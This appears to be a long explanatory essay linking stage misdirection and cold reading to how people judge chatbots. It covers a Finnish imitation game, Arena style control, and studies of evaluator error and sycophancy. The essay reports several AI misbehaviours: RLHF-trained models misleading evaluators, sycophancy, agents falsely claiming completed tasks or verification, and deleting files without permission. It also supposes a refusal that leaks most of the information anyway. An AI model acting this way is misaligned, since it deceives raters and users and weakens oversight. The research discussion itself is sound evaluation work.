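People often miss an event because they are looking elsewhere, but looking in the right place does not guarantee that they notice it. In a well-known psychology video, a person in a gorilla suit walks among basketball players while viewers count the passes, and many viewers never notice the gorilla. It is on screen for five seconds, long enough for viewers to look at it. But according to Barnhart and Goldinger, the psychologist Daniel Memmert found that how long people looked at the gorilla did not predict whether they noticed it.

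People who say they didn't see how a trick was done could be forgetful or cautious, and people who say they did could be guessing. Kuhn and Findlay (2010), in *Misdirection, attention and awareness*, tested for guessing with a trick in which a lighter vanished. They showed viewers a version of the video with the falling lighter digitally erased. None of these viewers claimed to have seen the lighter fall, although 40% guessed correctly when asked how the trick might work. At least in this case, viewers could evidently tell seeing from guessing.

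### Where the performer looks

Magicians say that an audience looks where the performer looks. Kuhn and Land tested this with the vanishing ball illusion in *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006). The magician throws a ball up and catches it twice, then pretends to throw it again while keeping it hidden in his hand. Many people see the ball rise and disappear.

In one version of the trick that Kuhn filmed, he followed the imaginary ball with his eyes and head, and 68% of viewers saw it leave his hand. In the other, he looked at the hand holding the real ball, and 32% did. With 19 people in each group, the 37-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 66 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small or very large. Kuhn told Scientific American that his gaze worked by cueing what viewers expected to happen.

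Most viewers claimed to have watched the ball the whole time, but they had often glanced at the magician's face before looking at the ball. On the fake throw, most people who reported seeing a ball at the top of the screen had not looked there.

Gaze helps this illusion but is not essential. Later experimenters produced it with a masked magician, and even when no real throws came first. Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016), in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, tested whether a vanish could work without an object. They showed 420 people four silent videos of a magician handling an object such as a coin or a crayon, then a fifth in which he mimed taking an object from a cup and making it vanish. In written descriptions of the fifth video, 32% reported an object that was never there. Unlike viewers who missed the cigarette, these people supplied evidence rather than overlooking it. A judge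 who reads a personality into a vague answer may be doing something similar.

*Magic and Misdirection* (Hergovich and Oberfichtner, 2016) reports the best test of which cues draw attention away. The researchers recruited 120 students and staff at the University of Vienna and showed each person one of five versions of a 37-second video of a cups-and-balls trick. In every version, Oberfichtner lifted a cup toward his chest, openly put a large green ball in it, and set the cup down again. The ball was fully visible for 100 to 134 milliseconds, and the versions differed only in what else happened at that moment. Each person then explained how the ball had got under the cup.

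| What the performer did while loading the green ball | Could not explain it after one viewing | After two viewings |
|---|---|---|
| Kept looking at the middle of the table | 1 of 24 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Looked up into the camera | 13 of 24 (54%) | 1 (4%) |
| Revealed a red ball where the cup had stood | 13 of 24 (54%) | 4 (17%) |
| Turned to look at the empty spot where the cup had stood | 9 of 24 (38%) | 3 (13%) |
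| Revealed the red ball and turned to look at it | 16 of 24 (67%) | 7 (29%) |

The top row shows that nearly everyone found the method when nothing competed for their attention, so the evidence was visible. With each of the four distractions, a substantial share of viewers missed it. However, the differences among the distractions could be due to chance, and the experimenters deliberately chose a trick that was easy to see through.

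Eye contact apparently shifted viewers' attention while hardly changing where they looked. Viewers whom Oberfichtner looked at spent almost as long watching the place where he loaded the ball as viewers in the top row did, but 13 of them failed to explain the trick, compared with one in the top row. However, the researchers averaged gaze over a full second, and the ball was visible for only about an eighth of that time, so we can't be sure that any particular viewer was looking straight at it.

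Some people may also have inferred how the trick worked without seeing the ball. Of the 68 who explained it correctly after one viewing, 23 said that they only suspected it. Hergovich and Oberfichtner think that many of these 23 had seen the ball but thought the question was another trick. If they had only inferred the explanation, the distractions hid the ball from more people than the table shows.

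Other tricks give less support to the magicians' rule about gaze. In Rieiro, Martinez-Conde and Macknik (2013), *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller's "Cups and Balls" magic trick*, the magician Teller loads a ball into a cup with one hand while the other removes a different ball. Hiding his face made no difference to the viewers. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a coin illusion that became more convincing when a black rectangle covered the performer's face. Hergovich and Oberfichtner reply that the large rectangle is itself a distraction, and that the fair comparison is a performer who looks somewhere else. A performer's gaze seems able to draw attention away from a method, but a well-executed sleight may not need it.

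### Which tricks survive a second look

Magicians advise each other never to repeat a trick. Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2018), in *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice—Unless it is Cognitively Impenetrable*, suspected that only some tricks need this precaution. They showed 40 acquaintances eight tricks, three times each, and asked them to explain the trick after every viewing.

Four of the tricks, including the vanishing cigarette, relied mainly on misdirecting attention. The other four relied on amodal completion, in which the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object. If two short rods stick out from behind a post, one on each side, people see one long rod, and they still see it after being shown the gap. A magician can use this to make a cut rope look whole.

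After three viewings, at least 42% of people had solved each attention trick, while fewer than 20% had solved any one completion trick. The attention tricks were easier to begin with, so the researchers also compared two tricks of each kind that only 5% to 10% of people had solved at first. Again, only the attention tricks became much easier with repetition. The performer knew the hypothesis and may have done some tricks better than others, but this would not readily explain why the gap grew as people rewatched the same recordings.

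Whether a trick still works when repeated does not depend simply on whether it relies on attention or illusion. In a survey of earlier results, *Expertise in magicians* (Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole, 2025) lists the vanishing ball among the tricks that repetition weakens. A simulated coin toss still works when repeated, and so does equivoque, the trick with the ambiguous touch.

Repetition can help viewers even before the deception happens. Barnhart and Goldinger showed 34 people three videos in which the coin stayed where it was, then the one in which it moved. Only 6 of them missed the move, compared with 18 of the 33 people who had no preview. This result went against magicians' advice to perform an innocent action several times before the secret version, so that the audience accepts it as normal. The researchers think that viewers learned to remember only the coin's starting place, which left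 them with attention to spare. The cup may also have become boring.

A judge can reread a transcript to make up for lapses of attention, but in an ordinary chat the judge gets no sign that there is something to look for. People who watched the cigarette trick again, by contrast, knew that a cigarette had vanished and that they had missed how. Even people who know they missed something can miss it again. In the coin experiment, nine of the 67 viewers missed the coin again on a further viewing, although the researchers had told them that their answer was wrong.

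Rereading should also do little to help a judge who has noticed the right feature but misinterprets it. Many judges in a Finnish imitation game seem to have made this mistake.

### The Finnish game

Segersven and Henttonen ran their game online over two weeks in May 2026. They expected the judges to win because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Finns are also heavy users of AI, so they might recognise its style. Of the 66 people who registered, 83% used language models at least monthly, and 36 completed the game.

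Each participant was a judge and a human witness at the same time. Judges typed questions that went to both another participant and the machine, ChatGPT 5.2. The two answers appeared together, so judges couldn't use reply times to tell them apart. After each round, the judge picked the human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. Judges could ask anything and had no time limit, but they had to complete at least three rounds before their final verdict. They averaged about five rounds each, 178 in all, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

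The model wrote its own persona after Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The character was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing fast on a phone. The prompt called for everyday expressions, unfinished sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and it allowed the character to forget things or be evasive. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, so length could not help the judges. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, length had helped people recognise GPT-4's answers.

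The judges' final verdicts gave an identification ratio close to 0, the value expected from chance, but 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a fair amount of skill.

The individual rounds are more informative because each judge completed several. The average ratio per judge was −0.03, with an interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, this interval corresponds to about 40% to 58% correct. Judges were not much better than chance at telling the two apart from a single pair of answers, though they might have had some skill. The study had no English-language group, so it can't show whether Finnish made the machine's task harder.

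### Five ways to look for the human

The two researchers sorted the 178 rounds by the reason the judge gave, so a round with a question about childhood memories counts as linguistic identification if the judge based the decision on grammar.

| Strategy | What the judge relied on | Rounds | Judges who used it | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Slang, spelling, grammar, punctuation | 58 | 30 | −0.35 |
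| Selfhood | Memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | 28 | 0.14 |
| Technical | What language models supposedly can and can't do | 24 | 18 | 0.29 |
| Situated | Access to the physical world, such as present surroundings | 14 | 14 | 0.00 |
| Sequential | Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | 6 | −0.11 |

Half the judges started with language, which was the least successful approach. A rough interval for the linguistic ratio, treating the rounds as independent, is −0.6 to −0.1, so these judges probably did worse than chance. The ratio for the remaining 120 rounds is about 0.13, so the linguistic rounds were enough to cancel the little skill the judges showed elsewhere.

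The advantage of technical probing is much less certain. Its rough interval is −0.1 to 0.7, and the difference from the other rounds fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). The difference for selfhood was just significant (p = 0.043), but the comparison group included all the linguistic rounds, which would make almost any strategy look good. Still, the result for technical probing fits the success of jailbreaks and gibberish in Jones and Bergen's games.

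The categories are also uncertain. When the researchers coded the rounds separately, they disagreed on 69 of them (39%) and settled these by discussion. And the codes depend on the reasons the judges gave, which may not be what decided the verdict. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a similar problem with spectators' accounts of magic tricks. In an experiment with four tricks, people who spotted the method believed they had been looking at it, but most had seen it out of the corner of an eye.

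The finding about spoken Finnish is more specific and harder to dismiss. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language in 23 rounds, always as a sign of the human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one round, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended not worrying about other people's opinions, in a colloquial style with a comma missing. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18, in more standard Finnish. The judge chose the colloquial answer as the human's because of the missing comma and the word forms, but the machine had written it.

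These judges were right less than half the time, so colloquial language was a sign of the machine. This is probably because the persona prompt told the model to write casually, while the people had only brief instructions and were taking part in a university study. The people who registered were also 37 on average, older than the character the model was playing.

### Attention or mistaken belief

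The judges' error resembles misdirection because they gave a conspicuous feature more weight than other evidence. But a magician times a distraction to cover a particular move, and changes it if it fails. The Finnish model used slang throughout its answers, whether or not they contained anything worth hiding. Its prompt specified slang to make the character believable, not to cover weak answers, and the model could not see where the judge was looking.

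The judges may have had outdated ideas about machines. Segersven and Henttonen favour this explanation and call it a gap in AI literacy. In earlier games of this type, where one person imitates a member of another group, judging players by their language was consistently the most accurate strategy, because outsiders used the group's language clumsily. A judge who uses this strategy on a language model will rely on something the model does well. In a rock-climbing game that Segersven ran with a colleague, a model was fluent in climbers' slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

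This account seems more believable than the attention account, since the judges named the cue and said what they took it to mean. A spectator who misses a falling cigarette can't name it. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, both are failures of readout, but the spectator never uses the evidence, while the judge takes it as support for the opposite conclusion. We can't tell from the Finnish judges' reasons whether they also overlooked something. The judge who wrote about the comma may have weighed the Bitcoin advice and rejected it, or may have barely noticed it.

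Tracking the judges' eyes would not show whether the slang distracted or misled them, because people can look at something and miss it. Rewriting both answers in standard Finnish would not show this either, because judges should improve without the slang in either case.

A better experiment would copy the cups-and-balls design and plant something for judges to find. The experimenter could edit a transcript so that the machine contradicts itself, for example by mentioning a sister after saying it was an only child. Half the judges would read it in standard Finnish and half in colloquial Finnish with typing errors. After the verdict, the experimenter would ask the judges what the witness had said about its family. Another group would read a version without the contradiction, to show how many people report one that isn't there. Kuhn and Findlay erased the lighter for the same reason.

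If fewer judges noticed the contradiction in the colloquial version, the slang would be drawing attention away from it. If just as many noticed it but more of them still chose the machine as the human, attention would not explain the mistake. They might believe that machines can't write slang, or they might excuse the slip as a young person's carelessness. To distinguish these two explanations, the experimenter could tell a random half of the judges beforehand that current models write colloquial Finnish well. If those judges chose correctly more often than the rest but noticed the contradiction just as often, mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

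The experiment would have to be much larger than the Finnish game. If 60% of judges noticed the contradiction in standard Finnish and 45% in colloquial Finnish, the experimenter would need about 170 judges per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

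## Style, confidence and flattery in ratings of quality and safety

In the Finnish game, slang misled judges who were trying to identify the human. In most chatbot evaluations, people instead judge which of two answers is better, whether an answer is correct, or whether a system is safe. Length, confidence and friendliness can sway these judgments too.

### A robot with a conjurer's script

Siskind, Nichols and Gomez (2024) tested showmanship directly in *Would you be impressed*. They interviewed working magicians, drew up ten principles, and applied them to the conversation of Haru, an experimental tabletop robot with expressive eyes and a childlike character.

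Several of the principles make a simple program look more capable than it is. Haru can ask which country a person comes from, give a prewritten reply if the answer is one of four countries, and change the subject otherwise. It can ask for a birth date, calculate the day of the week, and announce the day later while insisting that the person never mentioned the date. At the end it recites a poem about the person, who doesn't know that other versions exist for people who gave different answers.

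The researchers filmed a team member talking to Haru twice, once with the magical script and once with a plain script on the same topics. They recruited 34 viewers, more than half of whom had never seen or used a robot. Everyone watched the plain conversation and rated it on seven-point scales, then watched and rated the magical one.

Viewers found Haru more energetic, humorous and playful in the magical conversation, and thought it treated the person with more familiarity. They also thought the person was happier, more interested, more attentive and more familiar with the robot. On five of the nine questions about the principles, including those on emotional connection and the final surprise, viewers favoured the magical script. But scores didn't rise significantly on any item in a scale of expected rapport, which earlier research had linked to seeing a robot as a trustworthy partner. Viewers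 didn't rate Haru as significantly more knowledgeable either, although that question may have been unreliable.

This is weak evidence that the conjurers' principles caused the higher ratings. Viewers may have liked Haru more simply because they were seeing it for the second time, as the plain video always came first. The magical video was also over a minute longer. The person in both videos knew the hypothesis, which matters a lot because four of the higher ratings were about how engaged that person looked. Siskind and colleagues call the work exploratory.

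The viewers' comments are suggestive, though. One dismissed a feat of mental arithmetic in the plain version as "a simple calculation", while another called the birthday trick impressive, although it is hardly more difficult for a robot. The questionnaire at least measured liveliness and knowledge separately. The best-known chatbot rankings use a single vote for the better conversation, which would have combined the two.

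### How votes become a ranking

The most prominent of these rankings comes from a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026.

A simple win percentage would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each model a score R such that

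P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A never meets C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. A is therefore about 141 points above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. When no set of scores fits all the results exactly, the software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

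The formula does not include voters' reasons. If voters like long answers, a model that writes them gets a higher score, just as it would for being right more often.

### Taking length and layout out of the score

The group that then ran the site tried to separate the two in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Its method, called style control, adds terms for style to the same regression:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

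Here β is a model's score on a different scale. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ measures how much that feature sways votes. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a 20-word difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words.

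The regression can separate a model's score from the effect of answer length because the same model writes long answers in some contests and short ones in others. If its long answers win more often against the same opponents, the regression attributes the difference to length.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is longer by that amount beats an otherwise equal opponent 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

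The adjustment moved some models a long way.

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Five models, four of them in the table, had tied for sixth place, and controlling for style spread them from fourth to eighteenth. The leading model stayed first, so style did not fully explain high scores.

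However, answer length was not randomised. An answer that works through a problem step by step is both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression can't separate the effect of the length on votes from the effect of the reasoning. In such cases, style control takes away credit that the model earned for its reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials.

In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% to 46%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and vote for the answer that does it well. These percentages don't separate tone from the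 rest of the answer, so they may partly reflect better models writing more cheerfully.

Voters' taste in style also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the organisers noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and returned to the ordinary formula for that ranking while they studied this. In May 2026, they corrected for two more biases in votes from ordinary chats that had been turned into side-by-side comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

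### The Llama 4 entry

The site's most public dispute about style began in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and a version of one of them, Maverick, took second place. This version differed from the one people could download. The organisers said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the downloadable version to the ranking and tightened their policies.

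The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that, in those contests, the entry consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. It was also one of the models that dropped when the organisers controlled for tone and emojis. The public version did much worse, and a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

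In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Readers could not tell from that label that the score belonged to a different model from the one on offer. The gap between the two versions may also reflect more than style, because Meta has not shown that it changed only the style.

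Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, they say that their own open model, which competed on the site, seemed to be getting too few contests, and that they learned of the private testing when they asked the organisers about it.

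Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if style plays no part. If 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, choosing the highest score also selects the style that voters like best, even if nobody knew beforehand which style that was.

The organisers replied that it was not unfair if some companies chose to submit more tests than others. But in September 2025 they began marking scores from anonymous tests as "preliminary" until the model had received enough new votes after its release. This helps to correct for lucky scores, but not for a style that voters continue to like.

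### When style deserves the vote

An answer is more useful when people can follow it. Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and a friendly tone may be what someone wants from a conversation about a bad day. Arena itself makes this argument, writing in 2026 that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do", but it worries that style can hide errors.

There is also evidence that users value style less than other qualities. Caoui, an economist, estimated that improvements in models' intelligence accounted for 61% of a gain in the average user's welfare, and 71% for coding. The remaining 39% of the overall gain includes style and anything else that isn't intelligence. However, economists who estimate welfare from demand generally infer benefits from people's choices, so they would count a user who picks a persuasive wrong answer as better off.

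Whether a preference for style is a bias therefore depends on what the vote is used for. If a company wants to know which of two chatbots its customers will enjoy using, the uncorrected vote is a good guide, and style control would make it worse. If the company wants to know which one gives correct advice on drug doses, it would be wrong to treat a vote swayed by headings as evidence of accuracy, even if the voters behaved the same way in both cases.

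Confident wording can be useful in the same way. If a system writes "certainly" when it is nearly always right and "possibly" when it often isn't, readers should pay attention to the difference. But the wording can mislead them when it no longer depends on accuracy.

### Errors that people approve

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can spot bad grammar from the text alone, but they have to know or look up the facts to notice a factual error.

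In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared the results with their own more careful marking. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness was no guide to accuracy here, because the researchers had told the models which tone to use. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models' answers more assertive.

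Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines how this training affects the people who evaluate the answers. The models answered questions about a long passage and wrote programs. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers already knew whether it was.

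After training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed evaluators' simple tests.

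Nobody had asked for this, but training favours whatever earns approval. Where evaluators can't easily check an answer, a convincing argument earns as much approval as a correct one. Early chatbots could not watch a judge and adapt, as a magician does in equivoque, but training on human feedback does something similar in advance by adapting the model to thousands of earlier verdicts.

The models in these experiments are now old, and evaluators were short of time, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people approve errors today. A much larger audit provides more recent evidence. In July 2026, Arena began offering a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that anyone could check on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average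 probability wins on accuracy, and accuracy counts for 25% of the combined score by default.

Arena checked more than two million claims this way.

| | Ordinary chat | Chat with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Contests checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |
| False claims per answer (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.65 | about 1.1 |

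Answers based on a web search had a slightly higher share of true claims, but they made so many more claims that they also contained more false ones. A long answer can therefore win a vote and still mislead. Arena points out that an answer full of facts can look thorough while introducing errors, and that declining to answer avoids errors but usually loses the vote.

Across models, popularity and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more in the score. Google's and Anthropic's models tended to fall or stay level, while OpenAI's tended to rise or stay level. OpenAI was the only company whose main models had become steadily more accurate as they became more popular.

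The weak correlation in the audit shows that a model's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy, but it doesn't show that voters missed the errors. They may have noticed errors and decided that a helpful answer with one small mistake was still the better one. To find out, someone would have to ask them, as Hosking and colleagues did. The accuracy scores also depend on the AI agents that checked the claims, though Arena adjusted the agents' probabilities using claims that annotators had already verified.

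Developers can't avoid these problems simply by replacing human voters with software. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a method that ranks models automatically, using software trained on millions of users' preferences. Such software is likely to learn the voters' taste for style. Arena also reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

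### Flattery rated as quality

A chatbot can also please the person rating it by taking that person's side. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by AI systems "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that tested how people rate it.

The team first showed that the behaviour was common, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

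In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply. GPT-4o wrote the approving replies. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), the researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite them to give the opposite verdict in much the same style. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

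Participants rated the flattering version higher than the critical version in all three experiments. The table shows the estimated difference, in points on scales that ran up to 7.

| Experiment | Quality | Would use again | Trust in its competence | Trust in its morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
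| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Flattery raised quality ratings by roughly 9% to 15%. In the live chats, participants who had talked to the flattering chatbot also rated themselves about a point higher on being in the right in the quarrel, and were less willing to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

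A warm, chatty tone made much less difference than approval did. It had no significant effect on how people judged the quarrel or how they rated the reply's quality. This seems to conflict with the success of cheerful answers on the Arena site. However, Cheng and colleagues assigned the tone at random, while on the site tone varied along with everything else about the answer. The site's users also ask about many things besides quarrels.

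The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral reply, which the team left out because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results don't show how much of the difference in ratings came from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism. In the live chats, the critical chatbot was also instructed to find fault whatever had happened. Some participants had presumably behaved quite well and were right to give it a low rating. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of misjudgment, because a community of outsiders had found the poster at fault.

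Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues counted such remarks and found them about as common for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one. Nobody could therefore tell from these remarks which instruction a chatbot had received, much as a judge with a d' of zero can't tell a human from a machine. In the experiment with labelled replies, participants who thought the adviser more objective were also more influenced by its flattery.

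### Wording and conduct in safety ratings

For the moral trust scores, participants rated whether the system was truthful, genuine and considerate, and whether it had integrity. Safety evaluators might well ask users the same questions. In these experiments, a system could raise its integrity score by telling people that they had behaved well. This mainly threatens evaluations in which users rate their own conversations, because an auditor who reads someone else's transcript has not been flattered. Confident wording can still impress an auditor, however.

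The wording of a refusal can also mislead raters. A refusal usually loses a preference vote, but it may get full marks in a safety rating, where the rater often hopes to see a dangerous request declined. A chatbot can open with a thoughtful paragraph about why it must decline and then give most of the information anyway as general background. A rater who is short of time may judge only the opening. A blunt refusal that gives nothing away may also look less responsible than a polished one that gives away some of the information. None of the experiments above varied the wording of a refusal while keeping the conduct the same, so the size of this effect is unknown.

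The gap between what a system says and what it does can be wider for agents, which act on a computer by running programs, editing files or sending messages. An agent typically ends a task by writing an account of what it did. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers worked with such agents, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

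This also happens in ordinary use. In October 2026, Arena published an index of agents' behaviour based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. It counts unauthorised actions, false attribution, and cases where an agent deceptively claims to have finished. Newer models did better, but even the leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had not done.

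A rater who sees only an agent's closing account can't tell whether a statement like "I verified the backup before deleting the old files" is true. Suppose an agent deletes something without permission in 50 of 1,000 sessions and mentions it in its closing account in 10 of those sessions. Raters who read only the accounts can find at most 10 of the 50 violations, however careful they are. This is an encoding failure, because the text they read doesn't contain evidence of the other 40. If they also have a complete log of the agent's actions, they have evidence of all 50, and any violations they miss are readout failures.

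Using safety ratings in training could make the problem worse. If raters approve reassuring accounts more often than awkward admissions, training rewards reassurance and may not make the agent's conduct any safer. Wen and colleagues observed this pattern with reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Whether it also occurs when agents describe their own conduct needs to be tested, but the conditions are similar, since raters have little time and checking a claim takes far longer than reading it.

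## Expectation, cold reading and trust

Raters also interpret an answer in light of what they believe about its source. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a sentence by Thomas Jefferson that called "a little rebellion" a good thing now and then. Those who thought Jefferson had written it generally agreed and took "rebellion" to mean minor agitation. Those who thought Lenin had written it disagreed and took the word to mean violent revolution. Hyman (1977), who retells this experiment in *Cold Reading*, agrees with Asch that neither group was necessarily irrational, since it is sensible to use what you know about an author to interpret ambiguous words. Two judges can therefore find different amounts of insight in the same vague answer, depending on what they think produced it.

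Ray Hyman, a psychologist who read palms for money as a teenager, studied the extreme case, in which the words contain almost no information and the listener supplies the rest.

### One sketch for 39 people

In the classic demonstration, reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as that the student tended to be self-critical, had a lot of unused capacity, and was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

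The students rated how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch described them, from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Questionnaire | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (perfect) | 13 students | 16 students |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

After giving these ratings, the students marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. Only two students accepted all 13, so at least 14 of the 16 who had called the sketch perfect did not accept every statement in it. Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but didn't rate the questionnaire significantly higher. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

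The students were mostly right that the statements described them, but they wrongly treated this as evidence for a questionnaire that had played no part in producing the statements. Forer called checking a reading by asking its subject "personal validation". This check fails when the statements fit nearly everyone, because people will then agree with them whether or not the method behind the reading works.

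Three weeks later, after the students had learned of the hoax, Forer asked them to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 32 present, eight wrote down a lower rating than they had given, and none wrote down a higher one. Forer thought the eight were protecting their self-esteem, though some may have remembered the original rating and been unwilling to admit it. In either case, a judge's later claim to have been sceptical is poor evidence that they were.

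Forer had no comparison group, so his experiment can't separate the appeal of the statements from the effect of believing they were personal. Hyman describes later experiments by C. R. Snyder and his associates that separated the two. People typically rated such a sketch between 3 and 4 out of 5 when told it was true of people in general, and about 4.5 when told it was written for them.

Hyman and his students gave the same personality sketch to two groups at Harvard, telling one that it came from an astrologer and the other that it came from a new personality test. Expectation changed the overall verdict. Those who thought the sketch came from the test rated it significantly higher as a whole, although the groups did not differ in how true they found the individual statements. The astrology group pointed out that the statements would fit anyone.

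In another study that Hyman describes, 44 students each received a fake sketch and a genuine one. Two experienced psychologists had written the genuine sketches from the students' results on a standard personality test. Only 18 students (41%) picked the genuine sketch as the better description. The 95% interval, about 28% to 56%, includes the 50% expected from chance, so the students may have been guessing. Hyman concludes that personal validation is useless. However, the genuine sketches may have contained little accurate information about the students, in which case better judges would have failed too.

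### How a cold reading proceeds

Cold reading is a technique for persuading strangers that you know all about them. The psychic begins by claiming only modest talents and asking for the client's cooperation. They then explain that words may not convey the exact meaning, so the client should try to translate them into the terms of their own life. Hyman considers this the most important step. It makes the client responsible if the reading fails, and it gets them to search their memory for events that fit.

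The psychic then sizes up the client's age, clothes, hands and speech, and chooses general statements that suit that sort of person. Compliments alone are not very convincing. In Hyman's experiments, the best mixture was about 75% desirable statements that seemed specific and 25% undesirable ones that seemed true of most people.

Feedback from the client makes the reading more accurate. The psychic phrases guesses as questions, turns them into assertions if the client reacts, and drops them if not. Clients often reveal more than the psychic asked for, and the psychic later repeats it in different words. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked three quarters of the time. The client insisted afterwards that she had not said a word, and praised the reader for knowing so much.

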